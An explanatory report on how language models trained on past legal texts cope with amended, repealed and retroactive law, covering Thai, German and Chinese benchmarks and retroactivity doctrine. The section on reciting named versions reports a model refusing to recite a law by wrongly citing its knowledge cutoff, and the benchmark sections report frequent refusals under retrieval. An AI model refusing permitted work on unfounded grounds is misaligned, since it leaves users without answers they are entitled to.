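# How AI Systems Trained on Past Law Keep Up with Changing Law

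## How does law change, and what does a trained model keep of it?

A large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, including statutes, judgments, government web pages, law-firm newsletters and forum posts. People, including lawyers, therefore ask such models legal questions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which the use of these tools in legal practice rose from 14 percent in 2024 to 26 percent in 2025.

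The text a model is trained on ends at some date, but the law keeps changing. The model can then state a rule that no longer applies, fluently and with the right section number.

### The ways law changes

A legislature changes the law most visibly when it enacts a new statute. China's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2021, replaced nine earlier statutes. Far more often, a legislature amends part of an existing statute. Section 574b of the German Civil Code, for example, used to require a tenant who objected to the termination of a lease to do so in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, "text form", which includes email, has been enough. Repeal removes a statute or a section altogether, as Thailand has done with its Civil Service Act of 1992. Some statutes have an end date. The United States Congress passed its ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" in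 1994 for ten years, and the ban expired in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

Courts change the law too. A court overrules an earlier decision when it abandons that decision's rule. In 2022, the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, ending the constitutional right to abortion. A court can also invalidate a statute, as the Missouri Supreme Court did with HB 1606 in *Byrd v. State* in 2023. Invalidation is easy to miss because a legislature may leave the invalid text in its code for years. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of commercial legal research tools, reports an answer in which Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd* but misstated what had happened to the statute.

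Governments and agencies also issue rules under powers a legislature has given them, and agencies publish guidance on how they will apply those rules. Both rank below statutes and judgments, and both can change with little public notice. In early 2024, for instance, new European Union rules on occupational exposure set a limit of 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of a worker's blood. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a test of where models' knowledge ends, uses this change as an example.

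Each of these changes takes effect on a set date, often months after enactment, and the older rule usually stays relevant. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) states that, under the principle of non-retroactivity, the date of the legally relevant events generally determines which version applies, though there are exceptions. Old and new rules therefore remain in use together. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) describes this pattern in Ukraine, where courts apply pre-war statutes together with wartime legislation. Performance fell by 27.9 percentage points when the test moved from pre-war material to decisions from the full-scale war. The loss was smaller in the other direction, which the paper attributes to recent decisions containing both the old law and the new.

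### How fast: an audit of Thai courts

The largest count of this kind of legal change comes from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, November 2026) covers 156,650 decisions from four courts or groups of courts. It compares the text of each cited statute section in force on the day of the decision with the text current on 1 September 2026. It counts a decision as "drifted" if at least one cited section was amended or repealed in between. By this measure, 79,394 decisions, or 50.7 percent, cite law that has since changed.

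| Court | Decisions | Going back to | Cited law since amended | Cited law since repealed | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 51,566 | 1935 | 56.1% | 11.0% | 67.1% |
| Constitutional Court | 2,025 | 1998 | 2.7% | 59.8% | 62.4% |
| Administrative Courts | 101,315 | 2001 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 42.6% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 1,744 | 2016 | 19.3% | 3.9% | 23.3% |

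The courts differ partly because their decisions differ in age. The law cited in a 1950 decision has had 75 years to change, while the data covers only ten years of the specialised appeal court. The Constitutional Court is a special case because Thailand replaced its constitution in 2007 and again in 2017. But age does not explain everything, since half of the cases from the 2010s cited at least one section that was rewritten within five years.

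Legislative records show the same pattern. Of the 1,031 Acts that the Thai Parliament has passed since 2002, 567 (55 percent) amend or repeal earlier statutes, and the share rose from 53 percent in the 2000s to 65 percent in the 2020s. Most of these Acts therefore change law that a model may already have learned in an earlier form. Thailand also issued 3,299 royal decrees and 4,440 ministerial regulations over the same period.

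The 50.7 percent figure is the share of past Thai decisions that someone could misread by looking up the cited sections today. It is not an error rate for any AI system or the share of Thai law that has changed. It also does not mean that half of Thai precedent is bad law, since each court applied the text of its day. A decision counts as drifted if even one of the sections it cites has changed. In the 1,670 cases that the same researchers selected for a benchmark of AI models, 71 percent cited at least one section that had changed, although about 65 percent of the individual citations were still current.

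Many amendments also leave the rule unchanged. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that in 331 of 759 benchmark cases with amended sections, the amendment changed only the wording as far as the question in the case was concerned. Thailand, for example, replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in its rule on dividing marital property, which is still split equally. The benchmark cases are a selected sample, so we can't assume the same proportion holds for all 156,650 decisions, but it suggests that the headline figure overstates the number of changes that would alter an answer. In another respect the figure is too low, because it tracks the text of statutes and leaves out changes that courts make by overruling one another. How far it holds for other countries is unknown.

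### How a model acquires law

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they run a huge collection of text through it and adjust its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using examples and feedback, until the model behaves like a useful assistant. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and other sources such as synthetic text from other models. The company says it filters this material and removes duplicates.

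What a model keeps from training is closer to a habit than to a dated copy of the German Civil Code that it could later open. If thousands of passages connect a tenant's objection with the words "in writing", the model becomes likely to use those words when it continues a sentence about such an objection. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can state from its weights, without looking anything up.

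The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. The cutoff is not exact, and some developers publish two dates. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gives July 2025 as the end of the training data but January 2025 as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The company also states that a dated snapshot of a model does not change after release, so the knowledge of the law stored in its parameters stays fixed.

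Models stay in service long after their training data ends. Claude Haiku 3's training data ended in August 2023, and Anthropic retired the model two years and eight months later, on 20 April 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge to February 2025, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, and was still active at the beginning of December 2026. Pęzik and colleagues put the knowledge boundary of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o at about the end of October 2023. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with no change at that time for developers using its programming interface. Many users will have moved to newer models sooner, but a gap of two years between the last law in the training data and a user's question is quite ordinary.

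### Why old law can outweigh new law before the cutoff

A model may be unreliable even on changes that came before its cutoff, for several reasons. The simplest is the volume of text written under the old law. The standard from *Casey* governed American abortion law for thirty years. Judgments, articles and student outlines from those years present it as current, and nobody went back to correct them when it was overruled in 2022. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) includes a sample answer with this kind of error, which describes a real former standard under a *Planned Parenthood* decision but misstates the law today.

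Direct measurements of this effect in legal text are scarce. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that models' errors about court cases fall sharply once a case passes the 90th percentile of prominence. That fits the idea that the amount of writing matters, but the study compared famous cases with obscure ones, not old law with new, and its models are now several generations old. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted how often each year appears in phrases like "In 2015" in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open model with a 2023 cutoff. The most frequent year was 2008 in the main stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. Text that mentions 2008 may have been written later, but the data clearly contain a lot about the past.

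A second reason is how developers collect text. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies large parts of the web at intervals. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions, from 2016 to 2023, of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured which version each model predicted best. They call the date of that version the effective cutoff. For models trained on the Pile, a dataset with a single recent copy of Wikipedia that its makers had given extra weight, the effective cutoff matched the official one. For models trained on RedPajama, it was in 2019, although that dataset included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. The researchers found that old pages persist in new crawls and that older versions accumulate because deduplication software fails to recognise slightly different versions of a page as duplicates. They studied Wikipedia,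 not statutes, but they also count legal texts among frequently updated resources, and they warn of a layperson who takes tax advice from a model with a 2023 cutoff and gets the 2022 tax code.

Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this measurement on newer open models and obtained dates as much as five years before the cutoff. They treat the result mainly as a sign that the method estimates the cutoff badly. Their own test finds the year at which a model stops continuing "In [year] there" with "was" and starts to prefer "is" or "will". On average, that year was within about ten months of the true cutoff. Both findings can be right, because a model may date the present correctly and still reproduce an old version of a particular page. Legal questions depend on the version of that page.

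The third reason is that a model's knowledge becomes sparser as its cutoff approaches. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for sudden drops in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, scored 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and close to zero afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with a declared cutoff of July 2024, dropped in September 2023, and after that it declined to answer only about a third of the time. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's decline in the middle period reflects more frequent refusals, which are safer than wrong answers. The test covered news rather than law, but an amendment to a building code usually attracts less writing than the events in the test, so one would not expect models to know it better.

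### What people build around a model

Few people use a trained model on its own. In retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents, such as the current text of a statute, and places them in the model's input before it answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, which retrieval does not. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. It may include today's date, but this has a limited effect. In experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, giving a year in the prompt changed the year the models stated in 94.6 percent of trials but shifted the verb-tense pattern in only 1.7 percent. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running code, filling in forms on websites or sending email, as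 well as answer questions. An agent that relies on an outdated rule can submit a filing based on that rule.

The provider develops and supplies the AI system. The deployer uses it, as when a law firm uses a research assistant or a city runs a chatbot on its housing website. Often these are different organisations, and the deployer has no access to the training.

### Two opposite errors

Prior and colleagues distinguish two time-related errors that models make. In post-cutoff staleness, the model applies an old rule because the law changed after its training cutoff. In recency bias, it applies the newer rule even though an older version governs the facts.

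Suppose a country allows landlords to take a deposit of three months' rent, and its parliament lowers the limit to one month for deposits paid from 1 July 2026. In September 2026, a tenant about to sign a lease asks a chatbot whether the landlord may demand a deposit of three months' rent. The chatbot, whose model has a training cutoff of January 2026, answers yes and cites the correct section, but in the version that applied until the end of June. This error is an example of post-cutoff staleness. A model can give the same wrong answer about a change made before its cutoff if the training data contained too little about the change, and the user can't tell from the answer which of the two happened.

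Now suppose the provider releases a new model in 2027, with the amendment well represented in its training data. Another tenant, who paid three months' rent in March 2026, asks whether the landlord broke the law by taking it. The new model applies the one-month limit and tells her that he did, an error known as recency bias. The limit in March 2026 was three months, so the landlord complied with the law, and the old model would have answered her correctly.

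## Which version of a rule governs a given set of facts?

The landlord who took three months' rent in March 2026 complied with the law because the lower limit covered only deposits paid from 1 July. Applying the newest law to his case gives the wrong answer, and the same happens in real cases. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Thailand rejected a woman's claim to her late sister's old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The sister had left no spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary, but the 1999 text of the relevant section did not include siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them in 2015. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested a language model on the case, its answer matched the court's with the 1999 text but favoured the claimant with the amended text.

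Applying the law in force when the events happened works more often, but not always, because legislatures sometimes change the law for past events, courts apply new procedural rules to old disputes, and many countries give offenders the benefit of a later, milder penalty.

### The dates in the life of a rule

A single statute can have several relevant dates. After the scandal at the payments company Wirecard, the German parliament (Bundestag) adopted an act on the integrity of financial markets, the *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Finanzmarktintegrität*, on 20 May 2021. According to *Das Gesetz zur Stärkung der Finanzmarktintegrität*, a brochure from the accounting firm BDO, the official gazette published the act on 10 June, and most of it entered into force on 1 July. Its revised rules on checking company accounts entered into force only on 1 January 2022.

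A rule can be in force without yet applying to a particular case. For example, a draft German act abolished an exception that let some companies keep the same auditor for longer. Germany's chamber of auditors, the WPK (2020), noted in its comments on the draft that the change was to cover only audits of financial years beginning after 31 December 2021. For a company whose financial year starts in July, the change would have applied from July 2022, a year after most of the act entered into force. The European Legislation Identifier, a standard for describing legislation in databases, therefore has separate fields for entry into force and applicability.

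*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026), a survey of legal search systems, lists suspension and tacit repeal as ways a rule can end, in addition to the repeal, expiry and invalidation described earlier. In a tacit repeal, a later rule contradicts an earlier one without mentioning it.

Finally, a change has a date when it became known, usually before it takes effect. But a legislature can announce a change today and make it apply from last January.

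### The choice as a function

One can write the task as a function V(p, f, k), where p is the provision, f is the date of the facts, and k is the date of knowledge, meaning the last day of legal news that the answer takes into account. The function excludes every change that became known after k and returns the version of the provision whose period of application includes f.

With k in September 2026, the function returns a deposit limit of three months' rent for a payment in March 2026 and one month's rent for a payment in August. Suppose that in October parliament backdates the lower limit to 1 January. With k in November, the function returns one month's rent for the March payment, although an adviser who said "three months" in September was right at the time. Database designers call a record with both kinds of date bitemporal. De Martim uses their terms "valid time" for when a norm has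 legal effect and "transaction time" for when the official system recorded it.

The two errors from the previous section fit this scheme. In post-cutoff staleness, the model uses too early a k because its training stopped before the law changed. In recency bias, it uses today's date instead of f, which more recent training data won't fix.

Whoever fills in the function's dates still has to answer the hard legal questions: which event determines f, and whether the legislature or a court has moved the boundary between two versions.

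### The presumption against retroactivity

Barbara Landgraf worked at a plastics plant in Texas, where a colleague sexually harassed her. She resigned in January 1986 and later sued. The trial court found that the harassment had created a hostile workplace but that she had resigned for other reasons, and federal employment law at the time gave her no damages for the harassment alone. On 21 November 1991, while her appeal was pending, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 became law. It introduced compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, with a right to a jury trial. Landgraf asked for a jury trial and damages under the new Act, but the US Supreme Court ruled against her in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994).

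Two lines of precedent conflicted. In *Bradley v. School Board of Richmond* (1974), the Court had held that a court applies the law in effect when it decides, unless that would be manifestly unjust or Congress has directed otherwise. In an older line of cases, courts had presumed that statutes apply only to future conduct. The 1991 Act provided that it would "take effect upon enactment", and the Court held that an effective date does not by itself suggest that a statute applies to earlier conduct. Landgraf also relied on two narrow provisions that exempted certain older cases, arguing that Congress would have had no reason to exempt them unless the rest of the Act covered past conduct. The Court thought this put too much weight on minor clauses. It also pointed to a 1990 bill with express retroactivity language, which the President had vetoed partly because of that language.

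Under the decision's test, a court first asks whether Congress has expressly stated which cases the statute covers. If so, that settles the matter. Otherwise, the court asks whether the new rule would take away rights that people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct or attach new duties to completed transactions. If it would, the court presumes that Congress did not intend the rule to apply to those past events, unless the statute clearly says so. The encyclopedia entry *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)* explains that Congress and the states may generally legislate for the past when their intent is clear.

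Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that the harassment was already unlawful in the 1980s and that nobody has a vested right to do wrong. The majority replied that the extent of liability matters as well as whether conduct is lawful. This point is directly relevant to the auditor's case below, where the conduct was a breach of duty under both versions of the rule and only the amount of liability changed.

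### Procedure, and clauses that settle the matter

Courts usually apply new procedural rules to steps taken after the rules take effect, even in pending cases. The appeals court in Landgraf's case said that it applies procedural rules to pending cases but does not undo procedures already followed. A new right to a jury could therefore govern a later trial about older events. Landgraf's request for a jury failed because that right depended on the damages claim, which she had lost.

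Good drafters avoid such disputes with a transitional clause, which assigns pending or past cases to the old or the new law. The German act of 2021 has one for company-account examinations that a private review body had not finished by the end of that year. The financial regulator took these over and continued them under the new rules, so an examiner could be checking accounts from 2019 under a procedure from 2022.

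A savings clause keeps the old law in force for certain past events. US federal law has a general one in section 109 of title 1 of the United States Code. Under that section, repealing a statute does not cancel penalties or liabilities that people incurred under it, unless the repealing act expressly provides otherwise. Savings clauses are easy to miss because they are often outside the statute they affect. The transitional provisions for Germany's Commercial Code, for instance, are in a separate introductory act.

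### Criminal law

The presumption against retroactivity becomes a ban in criminal law. The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass ex post facto laws, which punish conduct that was lawful at the time or increase the punishment afterwards. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains the same ban. It also gives the offender the benefit of a lighter penalty introduced after the offence.

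Under section 2 of Germany's Criminal Code, if the law changed between the offence and the judgment, the court applies the most lenient version. It therefore has to compare every version in force during that period. Laws meant to last only for a limited time are an exception and generally continue to govern offences committed while they were in force. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, it entered a reservation to the rule that offenders benefit from later, lighter penalties. The version that applies can therefore depend on the country, even when the dates are the same.

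### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Renewals often come at the last minute or slightly late. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which let the FBI obtain business records in national security investigations, was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it several times before it lapsed on 1 June 2015, then restored it the next day with a new end date in December 2019. Shortly before that date, Congress extended it to 15 March 2020, then let it expire. The expired power remained available for investigations that had begun before the expiry.

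A model that learned only the original end date would treat the section as expired from 2006, while one that learned only about the renewals would treat it as still in force today. An end date printed in a statute therefore can't be relied on until someone checks for an extension.

### Overruling decisions

Unlike most statutes, a decision that overrules a precedent normally applies to events that happened before it, on the theory that the court is declaring what the law already meant. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule in all cases still open on direct review, regardless of when the events happened. Courts generally do not reopen cases that are already final.

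Some courts limit the effect of their own rulings. In *Defrenne v. Sabena* (1976), the European Court of Justice held that workers could rely directly on the treaty's guarantee of equal pay, but that only people who had already started proceedings could claim for periods before the ruling. An overruling decision can change the output of the function above for facts from years ago, even if the provision's text has stayed the same.

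### A procedure, and the auditor's case

These rules can be put in order.

1. Identify the legal issue and every provision it depends on. Different provisions in one case may need different versions.
2. For each provision, find the event to which the law attaches the consequence, such as a breach, a death, an offence or a filing, and date it.
3. List the versions of the provision with their dates of entry into force, application and expiry, including any renewals.
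4. Look for a transitional or savings clause in the amending act and in any introductory act. If one covers the case, follow it, within constitutional limits.
5. If none does, use the default for the type of rule. For rights and liabilities, this is the law at the time of the event. For procedure, it is the law at the time of the step. For crimes, it is the law at the time of the offence, or a later milder law where the country allows it.
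6. Check for court decisions up to the date of knowledge that invalidated or reinterpreted the version chosen.
7. State the version and the dates used, so that someone else can check them.

Prior and colleagues' benchmark of questions on German statutes includes a good test case. An auditor negligently overlooks serious irregularities in a large company's accounts and signs an unqualified audit opinion on 10 March 2020. The company later loses EUR 1.2 million as a result. Can it recover the full amount?

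The answer depends on several sections of the Commercial Code, which cover the duty to have an audit, how the auditor must conduct it, the audit opinion and the auditor's liability. Only the change to section 323, which caps an auditor's liability for negligence, matters here. The auditor breached its duty in March 2020, and that date determines which version applies, even though the company suffered the loss later and may sue later still.

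In March 2020 the cap was EUR 1 million for a company that was not listed. It is now EUR 1.5 million for companies that are not capital-market-oriented. The increase came with the act of 2021, as Brügge (2022) confirms in *Abschlussprüferhaftung nach dem FISG*, an article for an insurer's newsletter.

The next step is to determine when the higher cap began to apply. It may have applied from 1 July 2021, when most of the act entered into force, or from a later financial year, as with the change to auditors' terms in the draft. The opinion of March 2020 predates both. The start date would matter for an opinion signed in September 2021 on the accounts for 2020, and an adviser would have to read the transitional provision in the introductory act.

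The default for liabilities therefore applies, and the old cap governs. The company can recover EUR 1 million and bears the remaining EUR 200,000. Someone who relied on the current section 323 would wrongly conclude that the company can recover the full EUR 1.2 million.

### Formal models of legal time

Researchers in legal informatics were working on these problems long before language models. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) briefly summarise this work in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*. In 2002, Palmirani and Brighi described systems for managing successive versions of consolidated acts, and in 2006 they modelled the time dimensions of a change in the law.

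Governatori and Rotolo (2010) used defeasible logic, in which a conclusion stands until a stronger rule defeats it, to distinguish abrogation from annulment. Abrogation ends a rule's period of application on a certain day and normally leaves its past effects in place. Annulment removes the rule from the start, which changes answers about old facts and may undo the rule's past effects.

LegalRuleML, a standard for writing legal rules in a form software can process, records three periods for a rule. The time in force is when the rule belongs to the legal system. The time of efficacy is when it can produce legal effects, and the time of application is when those effects are applied to cases. All three periods can differ for a rule with a delayed start or retroactive effect.

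With such a record, software can look up the version for a given date in the same way every time. But people or programs have to enter the dates first, and Shah and colleagues observe that amendment records are seldom complete. Tacit repeal is also hard to enter, because there is no single event to record and someone has to conclude that two rules conflict. De Martim argues that a system should rely on an authoritative decision that recognises the repeal, or flag the question for a person to interpret, rather than infer the repeal silently.

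### Can language models make the choice?

Two Chinese benchmarks from 2026 test parts of this task. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* calls the task Temporal Applicable-Law Determination, or TALD. Its dataset has 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, after the Civil Code had replaced the earlier statutes. Half of the judgments cite the old statutes and half cite the Code. A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and must name the provisions that apply.

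China's Supreme People's Court has issued detailed rules for the transition to the Civil Code. Earlier law generally governs earlier events, but the Code can apply where it fills a gap or better protects the parties' rights. If the parties signed a contract before 2021 and performance continued afterwards, the old law governs disputes about performance before 2021 and the Code governs disputes about later performance.

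The researchers score a model by dividing the number of provisions it names in the right version by the number that either the model or the court selected. If a court applied two old provisions, and a model names one correctly, gives the Code's version of the other and adds an irrelevant third, the model scores one third. The main tests used four runs, each with 100 cases of each kind. The "reminder" column shows the effect of telling the model to consider the timing of events and retroactivity, without telling it which law to choose.

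| Model and setting | Cases under the Code | Cases under old law | Old law, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, max effort | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 0.682 | 0.410 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max effort | 0.717 | 0.323 | not tested |

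All nine models in the main test scored above 0.70 on cases under the Code and below 0.25 on old-law cases. Between 69 and 94 percent of their weighted errors came from applying the Code where an earlier statute governed. The newer models do better, but the gap between the two kinds of cases is still large, and more reasoning does not reliably close it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.406 on old-law cases at low effort and 0.329 at maximum effort.

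Lack of knowledge explains little of this. The nine models were right 88 to 100 percent of the time when shown the text of a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or its predecessor. They also scored above 80 percent on 16 abstract questions about which law applies. The paper concludes that the models have learned the rules but do not apply them unprompted, and the gains from a simple reminder about retroactivity support this. However, the researchers tested the reminder only on old-law cases. It might work partly by pushing models towards old law in general, and ruling that out would require scores on the other half of the cases. The answer key is also taken from what the courts cited, so it repeats any errors they made.

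In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the lookup in step 3, along with dating events and calculating deadlines. They gave eight models 3,800 items in nine sub-tasks. In one sub-task of 452 items, the model receives a statute's name and a date and must name the version in force. Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning on, did best, at 60.6 percent. The same model correctly counted the days between two events in a case 98.5 percent of the time, so date arithmetic was not the obstacle. On average, 85 percent of the version-naming errors had the right statute but the wrong version label. GPT-5.4, without reasoning, mostly left the label out, while LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal data, more often invented one.

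The results are compatible, because recognising which of two statutes a text comes from is easier than recalling which of several amendments was in force on a particular day in 1998. A model may therefore lack the dates in one case and fail to use dates it has learned in another, and a reminder can help only with the second problem.

Such tests are rare. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that only nine record the version of the statute. They also conclude that none grades a model on the version, which seems too strong, since their list includes TALD and LexKairos, which both do. Their own Thai benchmark uses the law in force when the court decided the case. That works for the claim on the Social Security Fund, because the death and the judgment both came before the 2015 amendment. If a section changed between the events and the judgment,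 this method could select the wrong text.

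## How often do models state the wrong version of the law?

In the Chinese tests above, models chose between old and new law that were both well within their training data. But if a tenant asks about a rule amended last spring, the model may never have seen the amendment. Prior and colleagues wrote questions to test this situation. Without tools, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome on 40 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24 percent. Neither model gave any answer with fully correct reasoning.

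### Questions built around an amendment

The researchers took dated versions of six German federal statutes, covering areas such as contracts, tax, building and criminal procedure. A program randomly picked sections that had a new version after 1 November 2024, by which time both models' training data had ended. For each section, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared the new version with the previous one and checked that the amendment was substantive, such as a change to a deadline or an amount. It then wrote a short case set after the change, with a reference answer. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed the results. Across the whole benchmark, they kept 312 of 697 questions, discarding any for which the old and new versions gave the same answer.

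One item uses the change to section 574b of the Civil Code. A landlord terminates a lease on 10 February 2025, and the tenant objects by email ten days later. The landlord replies that the objection needed a handwritten signature. Text form had been enough since 1 January, so the objection is valid, but a model that learned the older rule will answer that it is invalid.

The benchmark has 115 questions of this kind. Another 113 depend on an older version of a single section, and 84 combine several sections, at least one of them in an older version. Each model answered in four settings: without tools, with web search, and with two forms of retrieval from a database of dated statutes. In both retrieval settings, software extracts the date from the question and keeps only the versions in force on that date. The first setting then searches those versions by similarity of meaning, while in the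 second the model picks sections from the statute's table of contents.

Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it relied on and the version it applied. The table gives the percentage of the 115 post-cutoff answers with a full score, and the number of refusals.

| Model and setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Version | Refusals |
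|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, no tools | 40.0 | 0 | 13.9 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47.0 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, retrieval by similarity | 83.5 | 49.6 | 74.8 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, retrieval by contents | 83.5 | 46.1 | 73.0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no tools | 24.3 | 0 | 5.2 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63.5 | 17.4 | 55.7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, retrieval by similarity | 87.0 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 0 |
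| Claude Sonnet 3.7, retrieval by contents | 83.5 | 49.6 | 71.3 | 2 |

The zeros for reasoning mean that no answer earned full marks. Without tools, average reasoning scores were roughly 0.1 for Claude and 0.2 for ChatGPT.

Prior and colleagues attribute much of the 40 percent to luck, since many questions have only two possible answers. Random guessing would get half of those right, which is better than either model did on them. The reviewers had removed questions where the old and new versions of the law give the same answer, so a model that applied the old rule without mistakes would score close to zero. The 40 percent score therefore seems to come from a mixture of old-law answers and lucky ones. The scores for choosing the right version support this reading. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 46 times but earned full marks for the version only 16 times, so at least 30 of its right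 outcomes came without a fully correct choice of version. The same is true of at least 22 of Claude's 28 right outcomes.

The prompt told models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to reply with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. Without tools there were no texts, so a model that followed the prompt literally would have refused every time. Claude refused 22 times and ChatGPT never did. Assuming no refusal was scored as correct, Claude gave 65 faulty answers and ChatGPT 69, a much smaller gap than the one between 24 and 40 percent. For users, Claude's refusals were better than its faulty answers.

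Web search helped Claude far more than ChatGPT, perhaps partly because each model decided whether to search. Date-filtered retrieval raised both models' accuracy on outcomes above 80 percent, but about half of the answers still had some flaw in the reasoning. Prior and colleagues also tried retrieval without the date filter on some of the questions and report a substantial drop in accuracy, but give no figure. The test favoured the filter because its questions contain a date for the software to find, while people who ask about their own lease often leave the date out.

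### When the facts are older than the current text

In the other 197 questions, the earlier version of the law applies. In one, a police officer stops a driver on a Tuesday morning in March 2017 and orders a blood test without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful at the time. Since 24 August 2017, the police have been able to order such a test themselves for certain traffic offences, so a model that applies the current section will give the wrong answer that the order was lawful.

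Prior and colleagues used newer models here. The table gives the percentage of fully correct outcomes for questions on one section, then for questions on several sections.

| Model | No tools | Web search | Retrieval by similarity | Retrieval by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6 / 42.9 | 46.9 / 39.3 | 72.6 / 57.1 | 72.6 / 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 / 26.2 | 63.7 / 64.3 | 78.8 / 73.8 | 81.4 / 78.6 |
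| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 / 27.4 | 39.8 / 29.8 | 50.4 / 39.3 | 44.2 / 45.2 |

ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with web search than without it. It became more cautious with retrieval, and when the software searched by similarity, it refused to answer questions about several sections 20 of 84 times. DeepSeek gained least from retrieval, so a dated database does not help every model equally. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three, gave fully correct reasoning on only 37 percent of the questions about several sections when it chose the sections from the table of contents.

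The researchers looked for recency bias by splitting the questions at 30 October 2014. Models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the later facts, which would be explained by search engines favouring fresh pages. In the other settings the difference was small and not statistically significant. The results show that older facts are harder for models that search the web, but not that the wrong answers used the current text of the law, and Prior and colleagues call their evidence for recency bias mixed. The Chinese judgments in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* are better evidence because the researchers classified each error by its direction.

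### Reciting a named version

A model can also fail at an earlier step, because it can't recall what a particular version says. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected all 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 dated versions and split them into 64,849 entries. In one task, a model receives the text of a provision with the statute's name and date, and must give the provision's number. In the other, it receives the number and must recite the text.

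The best of ten models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8 percent of the time. Chinese courts often cite the paragraph as well, and the ten models' accuracy at that level was about a third of their accuracy at the article level. The researchers report that OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 frequently cited repealed or invented provisions. They did not count how many errors came from citing the wrong version, so Doubao's 41.2 percent error rate is not a rate of outdated answers. All ten models date from early 2025 or before.

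The examples show how a model can match the right article number to text that an amendment has replaced, an error that a lawyer would miss by checking only that the article exists. When asked for article 82 of the Securities Law as of 31 August 2014, DeepSeek-R1 with web search returned a rule on takeover bids. That rule was article 82 in 1998, but a 2005 revision moved it to article 89, and by 2014 article 82 prohibited the use of misappropriated public funds to trade securities. The model's reasoning included the source's 1998 date, but the model still used the text because other pages seemed to confirm it.

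Some refusals were also unfounded. Without search, the same model declined to recite a law from April 2024, citing a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, which was after the law's date.

### What the wrong text costs

Akarajaradwong and colleagues instead measured how much worse an answer gets when a model works from the wrong text. They ran 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, three times each on all 1,670 Thai cases. The model received the facts, the questions, the date of the decision and the sections the court had relied on. One run used the version of those sections in force on the day of the decision, and another used the version current on 1 September 2026. Three AI judges marked the answers out of 10 on the scale used in Thai bar examinations, which gives an answer with the wrong verdict at most 4.

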